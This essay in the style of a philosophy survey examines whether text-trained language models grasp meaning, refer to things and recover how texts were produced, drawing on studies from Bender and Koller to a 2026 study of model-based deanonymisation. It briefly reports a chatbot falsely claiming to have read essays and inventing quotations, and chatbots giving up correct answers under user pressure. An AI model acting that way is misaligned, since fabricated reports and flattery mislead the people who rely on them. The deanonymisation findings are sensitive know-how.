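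They proved that the learner can always succeed if each expression has the same value in every valid context, a condition they call strong transparency. Simple arithmetic meets it, since "2+2" has the same value wherever it occurs. To represent "2+2", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and tests whether each one equals "2+2". It stops at the first match, "4", and uses the position of "4" in the list as its representation. The search always ends, because the list includes "2+2" itself. The learner gets the same position for "1+3", so the second program only has to check whether two positions are equal.

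Variables violate the condition, because x may be 2 in one program and 6 in another. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages that the learner fails on because of this kind of dependence on context. Each language contains a symbol M, which stands for a particular number or for infinity, and programs that test whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner tries 10, then 1,000, then a million, and finds that each is less than M. M could be infinite, or a number larger than any the learner has tried. However many results like these it gets, both possibilities remain open, and the answer for some larger n depends on which is true.

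This is less damaging to learning from text than it sounds. Being able to run these programs would not help a learner, because each run would also show only whether one number was less than M. Finite evidence cannot settle a question about infinitely many cases, and this limits grounded learners too. People presumably learn languages without meeting such a demanding standard. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, although they expect it to be harder to emulate than code.

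Even in the successful case, the learner learns only which expressions share a value, not what that value is. It finds out that "2+2" and "1+3" are equal, but nothing in its list of positions connects them to four apples. A defender of conceptual role would call this a good part of meaning, but on Bender and Koller's view it is still form.

### Entailment from what people bother to say

Ordinary conversation contains few statements of equality, but Grice observed that speakers generally try to say things that are true and informative. In 2022 William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved that if speakers do this, one can extract entailment from an ideal language model, whose probabilities exactly match how often speakers say each thing. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "A dog is barking" entails "An animal is barking".

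The proof assumes that speakers weigh how much a sentence would tell the listener against the effort of saying it. Someone who has just said that a dog is barking would tell the listener nothing new by adding that an animal is barking. Someone who has just said that an animal is barking would also add nothing by repeating it. In both cases only the effort counts, so the odds of adding the sentence, as against stopping, should be the same. With x and y for the two sentences, the test for whether x entails y is whether

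p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop).

Every quantity in this equation is a probability of text, so someone with the ideal model could work out which sentences entail which others without knowing what any of them is about.

In 2024 Merrill and other colleagues tried a similar test on actual language models. The test identified entailments well above chance, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicted. They attributed the reversal to human writers being more repetitive than the proof assumes. People restate and explain what they have just said, so a sentence that adds nothing new may be quite likely to come next. The result is still good evidence that the models' predictions are sensitive to entailment, but it also shows that what can be learned from text depends on the habits of the people who wrote it.

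Some of those habits are misleading. Michael describes reporting bias, the tendency to mention what is unusual and leave out what is obvious. Writers mention black sheep because most sheep aren't black, and "pigs fly" may be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". A learner that treated frequency as truth could wrongly conclude that pigs fly more often than they walk. A better learner might work out what people leave unsaid, but its predictions still wouldn't always be true, since its task is to predict what people write. For example, when an early model called BERT was given "A robin is not a", its top two completions were "robin" and "bird". Michael points out that this doesn't prove the model lacked knowledge about robins, because nobody had trained it to complete sentences truthfully.

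### Matching patterns without a key

The remaining premise is that a learner cannot acquire a relation from data about only one side of it. Bender and Koller give an example in which the learner has data about both sides but no links between them. A model trains on English text and, separately, on a large collection of photographs without captions. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller think the model cannot answer, because nothing in its training connects the word "dogs" to what it refers to.

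A model might be able to match words to images by comparing patterns. In text, "dog" is used more like "wolf" than like "kettle". In photographs, dogs look more like wolves than like kettles. If the patterns among the words and the images are similar enough, and fit together in only one way, the model could pair the words with the images without any labels.

Computer scientists have done something like this with pairs of languages. They start with a set of word vectors for each language, in which words like "coffee" and "tea" are close together. Because people everywhere talk about much the same world, the two sets often have nearly the same shape, and a program can rotate one until it fits the other. It can then pair "dog" with the German "Hund" without a dictionary or translated sentences. Bender and Koller concede that if translation systems trained only on separate texts in each language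 became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That reply preserves their argument, but it also means that very accurate translation, which seems to depend entirely on meaning, would no longer count as evidence that a system has learned meaning.

Translation by itself only connects words to other words. A Chinese–Hungarian dictionary would not help Harnad's learner if she knew neither language. To connect words to the world, one of the two patterns has to come from perception, and a model trained only on text has no such pattern. The matching argument shows that text may contain enough structure to make the connection easy once some perception is available. The argument also requires the patterns to be asymmetrical. If swapping two colours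 left all the similarities among colours unchanged, the patterns alone wouldn't show which was which.

Colour words do show some of the necessary structure. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between colour words in models trained only on text with distances in a colour space designed to reflect how people perceive differences between colours. They found a significant correspondence, which was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. So text carries evidence that orange is more like red than like blue, but this doesn't mean that the models could pick out an orange tile.

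Other features of words are harder to recover from text. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings produced by several language models. The ratings covered non-sensory features, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is; sensory features, or how strongly people experience the thing through each sense; and motor features, or how much they use parts of the body such as the hands or feet to act on it. The models were most similar to people on the non-sensory features, less similar on the sensory ones and least similar on the motor ones. Models that had also trained on images were closer to people on features related to vision, but they differed from the other models in other ways too, so this only suggests that the images helped. The overall pattern fits the idea that people put some aspects of their concepts into words much more fully than others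 better than it fits the view that text teaches either meaning or nothing.

Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. They cite Dutch children who regularly watched German television without learning German, and toddlers who learned a new word from someone attending to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These findings suggest that children need interaction. But television has pictures as well as words, so the Dutch children had some of the grounding that a text-only model lacks and still didn't learn the language. The evidence is about what helps children learn, so it gives little indication of what a very different learner could extract from trillions of words.

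Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because they exploit the connections people have already made between words and the world through experience. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the mappings between them, to compare two routes from a question to an answer. A person can consult and interpret reliable material written by people, or ask a model and interpret its output. They count the model's answer as sound if the person could have reached every proposition in it by the first route.

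Their diagram has an arrow for experience from people to the world, but none from the model. This difference is one of the assumptions, so the mathematics cannot establish it. Their account does explain how a model could give reliable answers about ropes and bears without contact with either. But people also rely on words that others have grounded. Most of us know about quarks only from reading or hearing about them. Unlike O, though, we learned other words by dealing with things, and someone could use those words to explain quarks to us.

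### Rules for invented languages

The other half of the "stochastic parrot" charge, that models only recombine superficial patterns, is easier to test. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested it in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* by giving models descriptions of invented languages whose correct sentences look very unlike anything people write. They gave no example sentences, so a model could not succeed by copying one. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and Qwen (with and without a reasoning trace), and collected 50 outputs from each for every set of rules. They also searched eight collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

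Some of the tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. In one condition, the prompt listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In another, it described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely echoed the prompt, the two conditions should have produced similar text. In GPT-4o's output, the rare pairs made up a median of 0.2 percent of all letter pairs in the first condition and 57 percent in the second. For the Llama base model, the figures were 0 and 0.04 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

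Another task was to add an irrelevant verb after each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A second version of the instructions also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. Verbs that occur near each other in English are usually related, so this went against a strong pattern in the training data. All the models still chose less similar verbs when given the second version, although they varied in how reliably they added the ending.

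The hardest tasks were translations with an answer key. One combined about fifteen rules. In part of it, "-qw" marked the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future, but in another part these endings switched meanings. All the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did, but a model could do that by repeating endings from the prompt in roughly the right format. The other translation task prevented this by requiring answers in numbers and punctuation marks that didn't appear in the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 for Qwen with a reasoning trace, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and the Llama base model. Qwen with a trace also produced a few translations that matched the answer key exactly.

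Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that superficial patterns cannot explain this behaviour, even in base models. The case is strong for Qwen and GPT-4o but much weaker for the Llama base model, which showed the shift in verbs but failed the two tests that best rule out echoing. That matters here because it was the only one of the five models close to being a pure product of text prediction. Post-training may explain much of the others' success, but the study had too few models, differing in too many ways, to show how much.

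The successes also don't contradict Bender and Koller's central claim. One of the translation tasks involves phrases such as "her mother's cat" and "his cat's father". To translate them, a model has to keep track of who belongs to whom while replacing every word. That takes more than parroting, but it doesn't require knowing what a cat is. O could in principle learn to do the same with messages about coconuts and rope and still be unable to pick out a coconut.

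## Whether a language model's words refer to things in the world

The octopus could not pick out a coconut, but people often talk about things they could not pick out. In lectures in 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke observed that many people know nothing about Richard Feynman except that he was a famous physicist. That description fits many other people, so it cannot be what connects the name to him. Yet if someone who knows only this says that Feynman was born in Paris, she has said something false about him, so she can refer to him without knowing enough to identify him. A language model's words might likewise refer to coconuts even if the model could not recognise one.

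Kripke explained this with a chain of communication. Feynman's parents named their baby, other people picked up the name from them, and it passed from speaker to speaker until it reached her. Her word refers to the man at the start of the chain, even if she has forgotten where she heard it. Hilary Putnam argued for a similar view of general terms. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, he is wrong, because his word "beech" still refers to beeches. Putnam attributed this partly to the word's history and partly to deference, since ordinary speakers leave it to experts to say which trees are beeches. Both views are forms of externalism, which holds that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind.

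Putnam described an ant that crawls across some sand and happens to trace a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. He denied that the line depicts Churchill, because the ant has never had any connection to him and the resemblance is an accident. A sceptic about language models thinks that their text resembles sentences about the world in much the same way.

### Inheriting reference from text

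Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that externalism removes one of the main reasons for this scepticism. In their example, Luke first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from one sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and texts the claim to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of someone else. His text is still a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel, because the name he picked up traces back to Peano.

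Suppose a model trains on the same sentence and then makes the same claim. The sceptic says that the model received only form, which does not determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the model received forms with a history, written by people who used "Peano" to refer to Peano. The model has no access to that history, but Luke doesn't know it either.

Mandelkern and Linzen recognise that their argument leaves Bender and Koller's mostly intact. Bender and Koller asked whether a learner could learn the relation between words and what they mean, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer to things in the world. A model could write sentences about coconuts without having learned what "coconut" refers to.

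The argument also depends on whether the model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" to refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think chatbots' ordinary use of language is evidence that they do belong, but don't claim to have a decisive argument. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with a text screen as his only contact with the world. If he learned to use the screen competently, most people would probably accept that he could refer to Peano. This is good evidence that speakers can refer to things they have never perceived. It is weaker evidence that models can refer, because Izzy is a person, and we may be assuming that he intends to talk about the same things as his correspondents.

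### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Kripke thought that to borrow a name, a speaker must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark has no such intention, so she has not borrowed the emperor's name in this sense.

Mandelkern and Linzen reject a demanding version of this condition, on which a speaker refers to whoever fits her beliefs. Luke would then be referring to Gödel. They find it more plausible that a speaker needs an implicit intention to use the word as her community does. Young children seem to have this intention and ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do.

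Millière and Buckner describe three ways to defend inherited reference even if models have no intentions. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention Kripke requires. That intention ensures that a word's later use continues its earlier use, and developers build a model to continue the patterns of use in its training text. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement. She argues that mechanical repetition can pass on reference, citing children and cases in which people refer to something involuntarily. Emma Borg argues that the outputs have content through deference to the linguistic community. She holds that this content belongs to the expressions as types, meaning items of the language that anyone can use, and denies that the model has the "original intentionality" that agency or conscious understanding would require.

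Koch's reply is the most convincing of the three answers to Kripke, because it explains the purpose of his condition and how something else could serve it. Someone who names an aardvark "Napoleon" breaks with earlier use of the name, while a model that completes "Napoleon lost the battle of" with "Waterloo" continues it. But continuing a pattern of words may not preserve what they refer to, especially when the model puts them into new sentences.

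### Libraries and photocopiers

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, try to explain how new sentences could inherit meaning. They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and it still does in every printed copy of the biography, and would even in a photocopy made by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call the meaning of the words in such copies derivative. By their definition, only beings with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce text with basic meaning, which does not derive from other text.

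A photocopier never writes a new sentence, so Lederman and Mahowald consider some simple programs that do. One program copies single words at random from people's writing. Each word still refers to something, but if the program prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words are in that order only by chance. Lederman and Mahowald compare the result to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence. Another program swaps the names in a sentence that a person wrote. If it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because both its words and its structure come from people's writing.

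A language model must preserve more than the grammar of its training text if its new sentences are to be meaningful, since a grammatical sentence can be nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models also preserve intelligibility. Models trained on intelligible text write intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. If the intelligibility of the output depends on that of the training text in the right way, a model's new sentences can be meaningful even if it has no mind.

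### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for this view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical person, invent a new name for that person, and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. A harder case for the view would be a model that draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this but had not tested how reliably they could.

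They consider whether people's intentions might supply the missing reference:

- Raters' intentions during post-training seem unnecessary, because a base model could probably do the task too.
- Developers' intentions also seem unnecessary, since a team might have built the same model only to measure the probabilities of sentences.
- A user's intentions might explain the actual case, but Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to generate the prompt.
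- Readers' interpretations are the most promising source, but readers could equally interpret marks left by the wind.

The judgement about the random prompt is doubtful by their own standards, because they deny that randomly chosen words form a sentence, even when the words look like one.

Their alternative is that GPT-4 intended the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. An intention to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight" would explain both what GPT-4 wrote and how it would answer further questions. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should treat new names like this one as some evidence that models have such states.

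A simpler explanation may be that the description of Marion Starlight picks out Robespierre. Its words have their ordinary inherited meanings, and together they fit him. Kripke allowed that a description can introduce a name, as when the police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that facts about the world can determine what a new name refers to, whatever the speaker intended. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and wants to describe Paul Barras, another figure of the Revolution, but misremembers the facts and describes Robespierre. They conclude that her text is about Robespierre.

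Her invented name had no history, whereas "Peano" already had one when Luke picked it up, so there is more reason to think that her description determines what the name refers to. This is a reply to the objection that she described Barras wrongly, as Luke described Peano wrongly. If that is right, a model's new names can refer without the model having intentions, though something still has to make the text a description of a real person and not fiction. In GPT-4's case, the user's request for true facts could do that.

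### The case that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that neither history nor design can replace a speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see it is a piece of sports equipment and reasonably assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, "bat" meant the animal she had in mind, despite her listeners' interpretation.

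They argue that the problem is general. In British English "boot" can mean part of a car, while in Canadian English it means footwear, so Sita's intention determines which variety she is speaking. Any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages. Something must connect the string to one set of conventions for it to have a meaning on a particular occasion, and they think only the speaker's attitudes can do that.

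Critics often reply that such theories demand too much. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, cites a two-year-old who says "want" while pointing at a cookie, small talk, and the set phrases of priests and officials. These are good counterexamples to the claim that all language use must fit Grice's original analysis, in which the speaker intends the listener to respond partly because the listener recognises that intention. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only an implicit intention, which Sita has if her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

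Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models' outputs have meaning. They point out that a tokeniser gives "bat" the same number whatever it means, that training rewards only the prediction of tokens, and that the same architecture can learn from protein data or brain scans. They argue that the outputs have only "ersatz meaning", which arises because readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote them. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, readers assume that it means the animals because this interpretation makes the answer relevant and informative.

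Their account of how models work is the weakest part of their case. It overlooks attention, which can separate the two senses of "bat", and its appeal to training comes close to the redescription fallacy. Their thought experiment is a better argument. They imagine a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical properties as English texts, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and produce the same output. So nothing inside the model could make its words mean what they mean in English.

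An externalist can accept this. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about their liquids, but their word "water" would have referred to different things. By the same reasoning, two identical models could write about different things because they learned from different communities. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that photocopies are meaningful, and a photocopier would print the same marks whatever language the original was in. They still object that a photocopier preserves a whole text, whereas a model breaks texts up and recombines them.

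That complaint has some force for names that many people share. Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask whether a chatbot that tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score refers to the boxer Muhammad Ali, if Ali is the main source of "Muhammad" in the training text. A defender of inherited reference can reply that the customer's name came from the conversation or his bank's records and has its own history. But the defender then has to explain how the model's output continues that history rather than the boxer's.

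### What slips of the tongue show

Stone and Stojnić reach the opposite conclusion without attributing intentions to chatbots, because they deny that people's words need matching intentions either. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue says, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." Her answer is false, and she loses the point. She didn't intend to say "rats", so the word can't have got its meaning from an intention to use it. In another of their examples, a doctor means to remind his child about school but accidentally texts a nurse, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse tests a patient at four, he can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

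On their account, a word's identity depends on which item the speaker's language system selected. In psychologists' models of speech, a concept activates several related words in the speaker's mental dictionary, and the system selects the most active one, even if it is the wrong one. The word's history and the conventions of the language then provide its meaning. This also seems to explain why Sita's "bat" was the word for the animal, since her thought about an animal would have activated that word.

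Stone and Stojnić think language models select words in a sufficiently similar way. Training moves the vectors for "racket" in one direction when the word appears near "tennis" and "serve", and in another when it appears near "din" and "banging". They cite evidence that trained models distinguish word senses this way.

However, the slips don't fully refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye. The contestant was trying to speak English, and perhaps the sound she made counted as an English word because of that general intention. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program. The program has no intention of following the rules, but its outputs count as moves because its designers built it to act in accordance with them. Like Koch, they rely on design to replace the general intention. Someone who accepts the comparison has little reason to insist on intentions for words whose meanings the language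 determines.

Pronouns are harder. Stone and Stojnić report that people hear a mistake in "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", as if "her" referred to Reagan, although Thatcher would make better sense. They say this impression persists even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher, so they conclude that linguistic rules determine what pronouns refer to. But the rules sometimes allow two interpretations. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz may be retaliating against Phil or joining in against Stanley. According to Stone and Stojnić, the sentence has two underlying structures, each of which determines who "him" is. They don't explain what would give a chatbot's sentence one structure rather than the other.

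They also argue that criticism of what chatbots say depends on the outputs having meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It claimed to have read "every word" and quoted lines she had not written. Calling these claims false treats them as meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the claims are false only on the interpretation that readers pretend is correct, but then every complaint about a chatbot's honesty would be part of the pretence.

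Stone and Stojnić's view commits them to very little about minds. They would say that a mindless program that paraphrased retrieved passages also produced meaningful output. In their view, the meaning of a chatbot's sentence doesn't show that the chatbot itself means anything by it.

### Whether training can make internal states about the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the vectors inside a model, as well as the words it produces, can be about things in the world. They distinguish five notions of grounding and argue that the problem concerns referential grounding, which connects a representation to what it represents. Another of the five, sensorimotor grounding, connects a representation to perception and action.

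In the theory behind their answer, which Millière and Buckner explain, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. These two conditions don't explain how a representation could be wrong. Suppose a frog has a nerve cell that responds to flies and sometimes to bees. If the cell represented whatever set it off, it would represent "fly or bee", and its response could never be an error. Many philosophers therefore add that a state represents what it has the *function* of tracking. If evolution selected the cell because it helped frogs catch flies, its response to a bee is an error. Learning can also select states for what they do, so it can give them functions.

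Training a model to predict text seems to give its internal states only the function of tracking text. If a writer mistakenly called Sydney the capital of Australia, a base model that predicts "Sydney" in that passage has done what its training rewards. In post-training, raters may instead reward "Canberra" because it is correct. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this kind of feedback can select internal states for tracking facts about the world, so that a state that leads to "Sydney" fails at its function. The states are also causally connected to Australia, because people who had dealings with the country wrote the training text.

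On this view, a model's words can refer to things without cameras or a body, because text can provide the causal connection and feedback can provide the function. Adding cameras or a body would not guarantee reference. A model that learned only to predict which captions accompany which photographs would have a more direct causal connection to dogs, but its states might still have only the function of matching captions to images. A robot body alone would not determine what a model's internal states have the function of tracking.

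Lederman and Mahowald object that base models, which have had no such feedback, also produce text that seems meaningful. This is a problem for the theory if it is meant to explain what words mean. But a base model's words could inherit reference from human text even if its internal states didn't have the function of tracking the world, so the two views can be combined.

A more serious difficulty is that raters don't reward truth itself. Stone and Stojnić cite research in which chatbots abandoned correct answers when users challenged them, and raters often preferred a convincing defence of a user's mistake to a correction. Feedback like this may select states for tracking what raters will approve of, which would repeat the frog's "fly or bee" problem. Training on checked answers avoids this in mathematics and programming, but it helps less with coconuts, because the checker usually has only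 a text about coconuts to compare the answer with.

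## What a text preserves of the process that produced it

A text about coconuts exists because somebody had experience with coconuts, or read about them, and then thought about what to write. When people claim that a model has recovered the process behind its training text, they mean those events and thoughts. This claim goes beyond meaning and reference, because a reader can know exactly what a sentence means without knowing how the writer came to write it. For example, "Add the butter slowly" may come from a cook who ruined a dozen sauces, a chemist who understands emulsions, or someone who copied it from another cookbook.

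Decoding a text's content means working out what it says, while recovering the process behind it means working out what produced the text or learning to carry out that process oneself.

### Four grades of recovery

Suppose a worksheet contains the line 52 − 17 = 45. The correct answer is 35. Someone studying this line might recover any of four things:

1. **Content:** what the text says. The writer gives 45 as the difference between 52 and 17.
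2. **The author's traits and situation.** The writer is probably a young child doing schoolwork.
3. **The procedure:** the steps the author followed, whatever carried them out. The child may have taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so that 7 − 2 gave 5 and 5 − 1 gave 4.
4. **The mechanism:** whatever carried out those steps. The child might remember that 7 − 2 is 5, count on her fingers or picture a row of numbers.

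Success at one grade doesn't guarantee success at the next. Anyone who reads numerals can understand the line without learning much about who wrote it. A teacher may know a pupil well and still be wrong for months about how he adds. A computer program can follow a child's procedure exactly, although a computer works nothing like a child's brain. Success at a later grade also doesn't require success at an earlier one, since a program could identify the procedure from the answers without any information about the child's age or school.

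### Diagnosing a child's arithmetic

Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, investigated how to work out a child's procedure from written answers. They borrowed the programmers' word "bug" for a systematic fault in a procedure. One boy's addition mistakes were almost perfectly consistent, though his teacher thought for much of a school year that they were random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit. He gave 3,191 as the sum of 2,975 and 1,828, because 5 + 8 is 13 (write 1), 7 + 2 is 9, 9 + 8 is 17 (write 1), and 2 + 1 is 3. This sum was part of a word problem, and he had done it on scratch paper, so the teacher saw only the wrong answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

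The child who wrote 45 might have followed the smaller-from-larger rule. She might instead have borrowed ten to turn the 2 into 12, worked out that 12 − 7 is 5, and then forgotten to reduce the 5 in the tens column to 4. That also gives 45. Or she might know the correct method and have made a slip.

Confusing these explanations can do harm. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a boy named Max answers 253 to 437 − 284, and his instructor tells him that he forgot to subtract 1 from the 4 when he borrowed. But Max subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column and never borrows. He can't follow the correction and decides that he must be stupid, and his instructor comes to the same conclusion when the teaching has no effect.

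A few more answers can make a slip an unlikely explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that one child in twenty follows the smaller-from-larger rule, and that the rest know the correct method but have a one-in-twenty chance, on each problem, of slipping to exactly the answer the rule would give. Before we see any answers, the odds are 19 to 1 against a child following the rule. Each answer that fits the rule multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 20, so they are about even after one such answer, about 21 to 1 for the rule after two, and about 421 to 1 after three.

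Only a problem on which the two rules give different answers can rule out the borrowing mistake. When the lower digit in a column is larger than the upper one by d, the smaller-from-larger rule gives d, and borrowing without reducing the next column gives 10 − d. The two agree only when d is 5, as it is in 52 − 17 and in Max's problem. A child could answer a hundred problems where d is 5 without revealing which rule she followed. Her answer to 52 − 18 would show which, because the first rule gives 46 and the second gives 44. So a large amount of text may not be enough to identify a procedure if it lacks the cases in which the candidates differ.

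Brown and colleagues built a game, BUGGY, to give teachers practice at choosing such cases. A program plays a pupil with a bug, and the teachers set it problems. One team saw the program answer 13 to 17 + 5, then tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79 and got 15 and 23. They decided that it was adding the carry to the units digit within each column, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. That rule fits all three answers, but so does the program's actual bug, which was to add up every digit in the problem. The team found out when the game tested them on 21 + 39, where their rule gives 51 but the program answered 15.

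The teachers could then set more varied problems until they found the bug, but a model learning from a fixed collection of text has only the problems that people happened to write down.

The game also showed that finding a procedure is a different skill from carrying it out. Before playing, 24 trainee teachers each took a test with ten sets of wrong answers, seven of which could each be explained by a single bug. Of these 168 sets (seven per teacher), the teachers fully explained 55 and left about 50 unattempted. After about an hour and a half of play, they explained 75 on a similar test. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a test for the second time.

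Some different bugs produce the same answer to every problem, so even the best choice of problems can't distinguish them. Suppose one child adds each column without carrying, counts how many carries there should have been, and writes that number at the front of the answer. Another child writes each carry to the left of the next digit in the top number, so that a carried 1 turns a 9 into 19. Both answer 2357 to 298 + 169, and they agree on every other addition problem. Their working might reveal the difference, since one keeps a tally and the other writes extra digits beside the top number.

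### How far the diagnoses go

*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) says that a child has a bug only if the bug reproduces all of the child's answers on a test, down to the digit. By then, diagnostic programs had analysed thousands of pupils' work, and known bugs could account for a substantial number of the errors, but many children's answers still didn't fit any known bug. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reported that such programs had failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

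One reason is that children change bugs. *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, an online summary of the theory's later development, quotes the explanation that the child has a stable but incomplete procedure, so she gets stuck on some problems. She may need to borrow from a zero, for example, and not know how. She then tries anything that lets her continue, and may try something different next time. If this is right, the child's answers vary although her underlying procedure does not. An investigator who looked only for a fixed rule that produced the answers would miss that procedure.

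Even a perfect diagnosis would not establish the mechanism. Brown and colleagues note that their program necessarily finds 7 − 2 in a different way from a child. Their model specifies which steps call on which others and what results they return, but deliberately leaves out how the computer performs them. Brown and VanLehn represent an incomplete procedure as the correct one with parts deleted, but they deny that this means the child once knew those parts and forgot them; she may never have learned them.

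### How good a record text is

There is reason for optimism about recovering the process that produced a text. People use text mostly to describe events or their own thoughts, so a large collection of text is a record of both. Worked solutions, laboratory notebooks and the edit histories of computer programs record processes step by step. The moves in a recorded chess game also carry information about the players' skill. A forum thread about a split hollandaise may contain the failed attempt, several theories about why it failed, and a report of which remedy worked. Other authors may spell out the steps that one author skips.

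The opposing case is that most published text is a finished product. Authors delete their drafts and seldom mention their failed attempts. A published proof usually presents its steps in an order a reader can check, even if the mathematician guessed the result first and looked for reasons afterwards. Authors also leave out knowledge they can't put into words. A cook who judges a sauce by its sheen may write only "whisk until thick". Many processes can also produce the same sentence. Someone who writes that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq may have lived there, looked at an atlas or repeated what a friend said.

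These considerations are compatible because they apply to different texts and to different degrees of recovering the process. A finished text can record people's conclusions very well but be a poor record of how they reached them. But a process can also leave evidence in a text that never mentions it. Max's worksheet answers follow from a rule that he didn't write down and might not be able to state. The cook's unspoken knowledge might likewise show in her advice about which sauces are worth rescuing.

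No amount of text can help us tell two possible processes apart if both would produce every text with the same probability. But if the probabilities differ, enough varied text can in principle distinguish the processes, even if no author describes either. So the omission of drafts and dead ends doesn't by itself prove that the process can't be recovered from text. The sceptic has to show that the missing steps make no difference to anything people write.

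Some critics accept that models have learned many facts and algorithms from text, but doubt that they have learned to form new concepts the way people do. This limit is more plausible than the general claim that text loses information. A paper that introduces a concept usually shows how to use it, but seldom shows the worse ideas the concept replaced or how the author noticed that they were worse. Letters and notebooks preserve some of this, but there are far fewer of them than finished papers.

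### What posts reveal about their authors

The best evidence that text preserves more than its content concerns the author's traits and situation. Earlier research found that language models can infer personal attributes from people's forum posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) investigated whether models could also identify the person.

Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave descriptions based on the posts to a model that could search the web. It correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. In a larger test, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. When the researchers set it to answer only if it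 was very confident, so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, it found 45.1 percent of the true matches. An older method that compared lists of attributes found 0.1 percent.

The system found a much larger share of the matches when people had written more. In a test with Reddit users who discussed films in two places, it found 3.1 percent of the matches among people who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1 percent among those who had mentioned ten or more. In this test, 90 percent of the matches it proposed were correct. As with Max's worksheet, details that reveal little separately can identify someone when combined.

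These numbers probably overstate the danger to a typical anonymous author. Lermen and colleagues point out that people who publicly link their accounts may not care much about anonymity, so their posts are likely easier to identify. They also think the models use the same clues as a skilled human investigator and mainly make the work cheaper.

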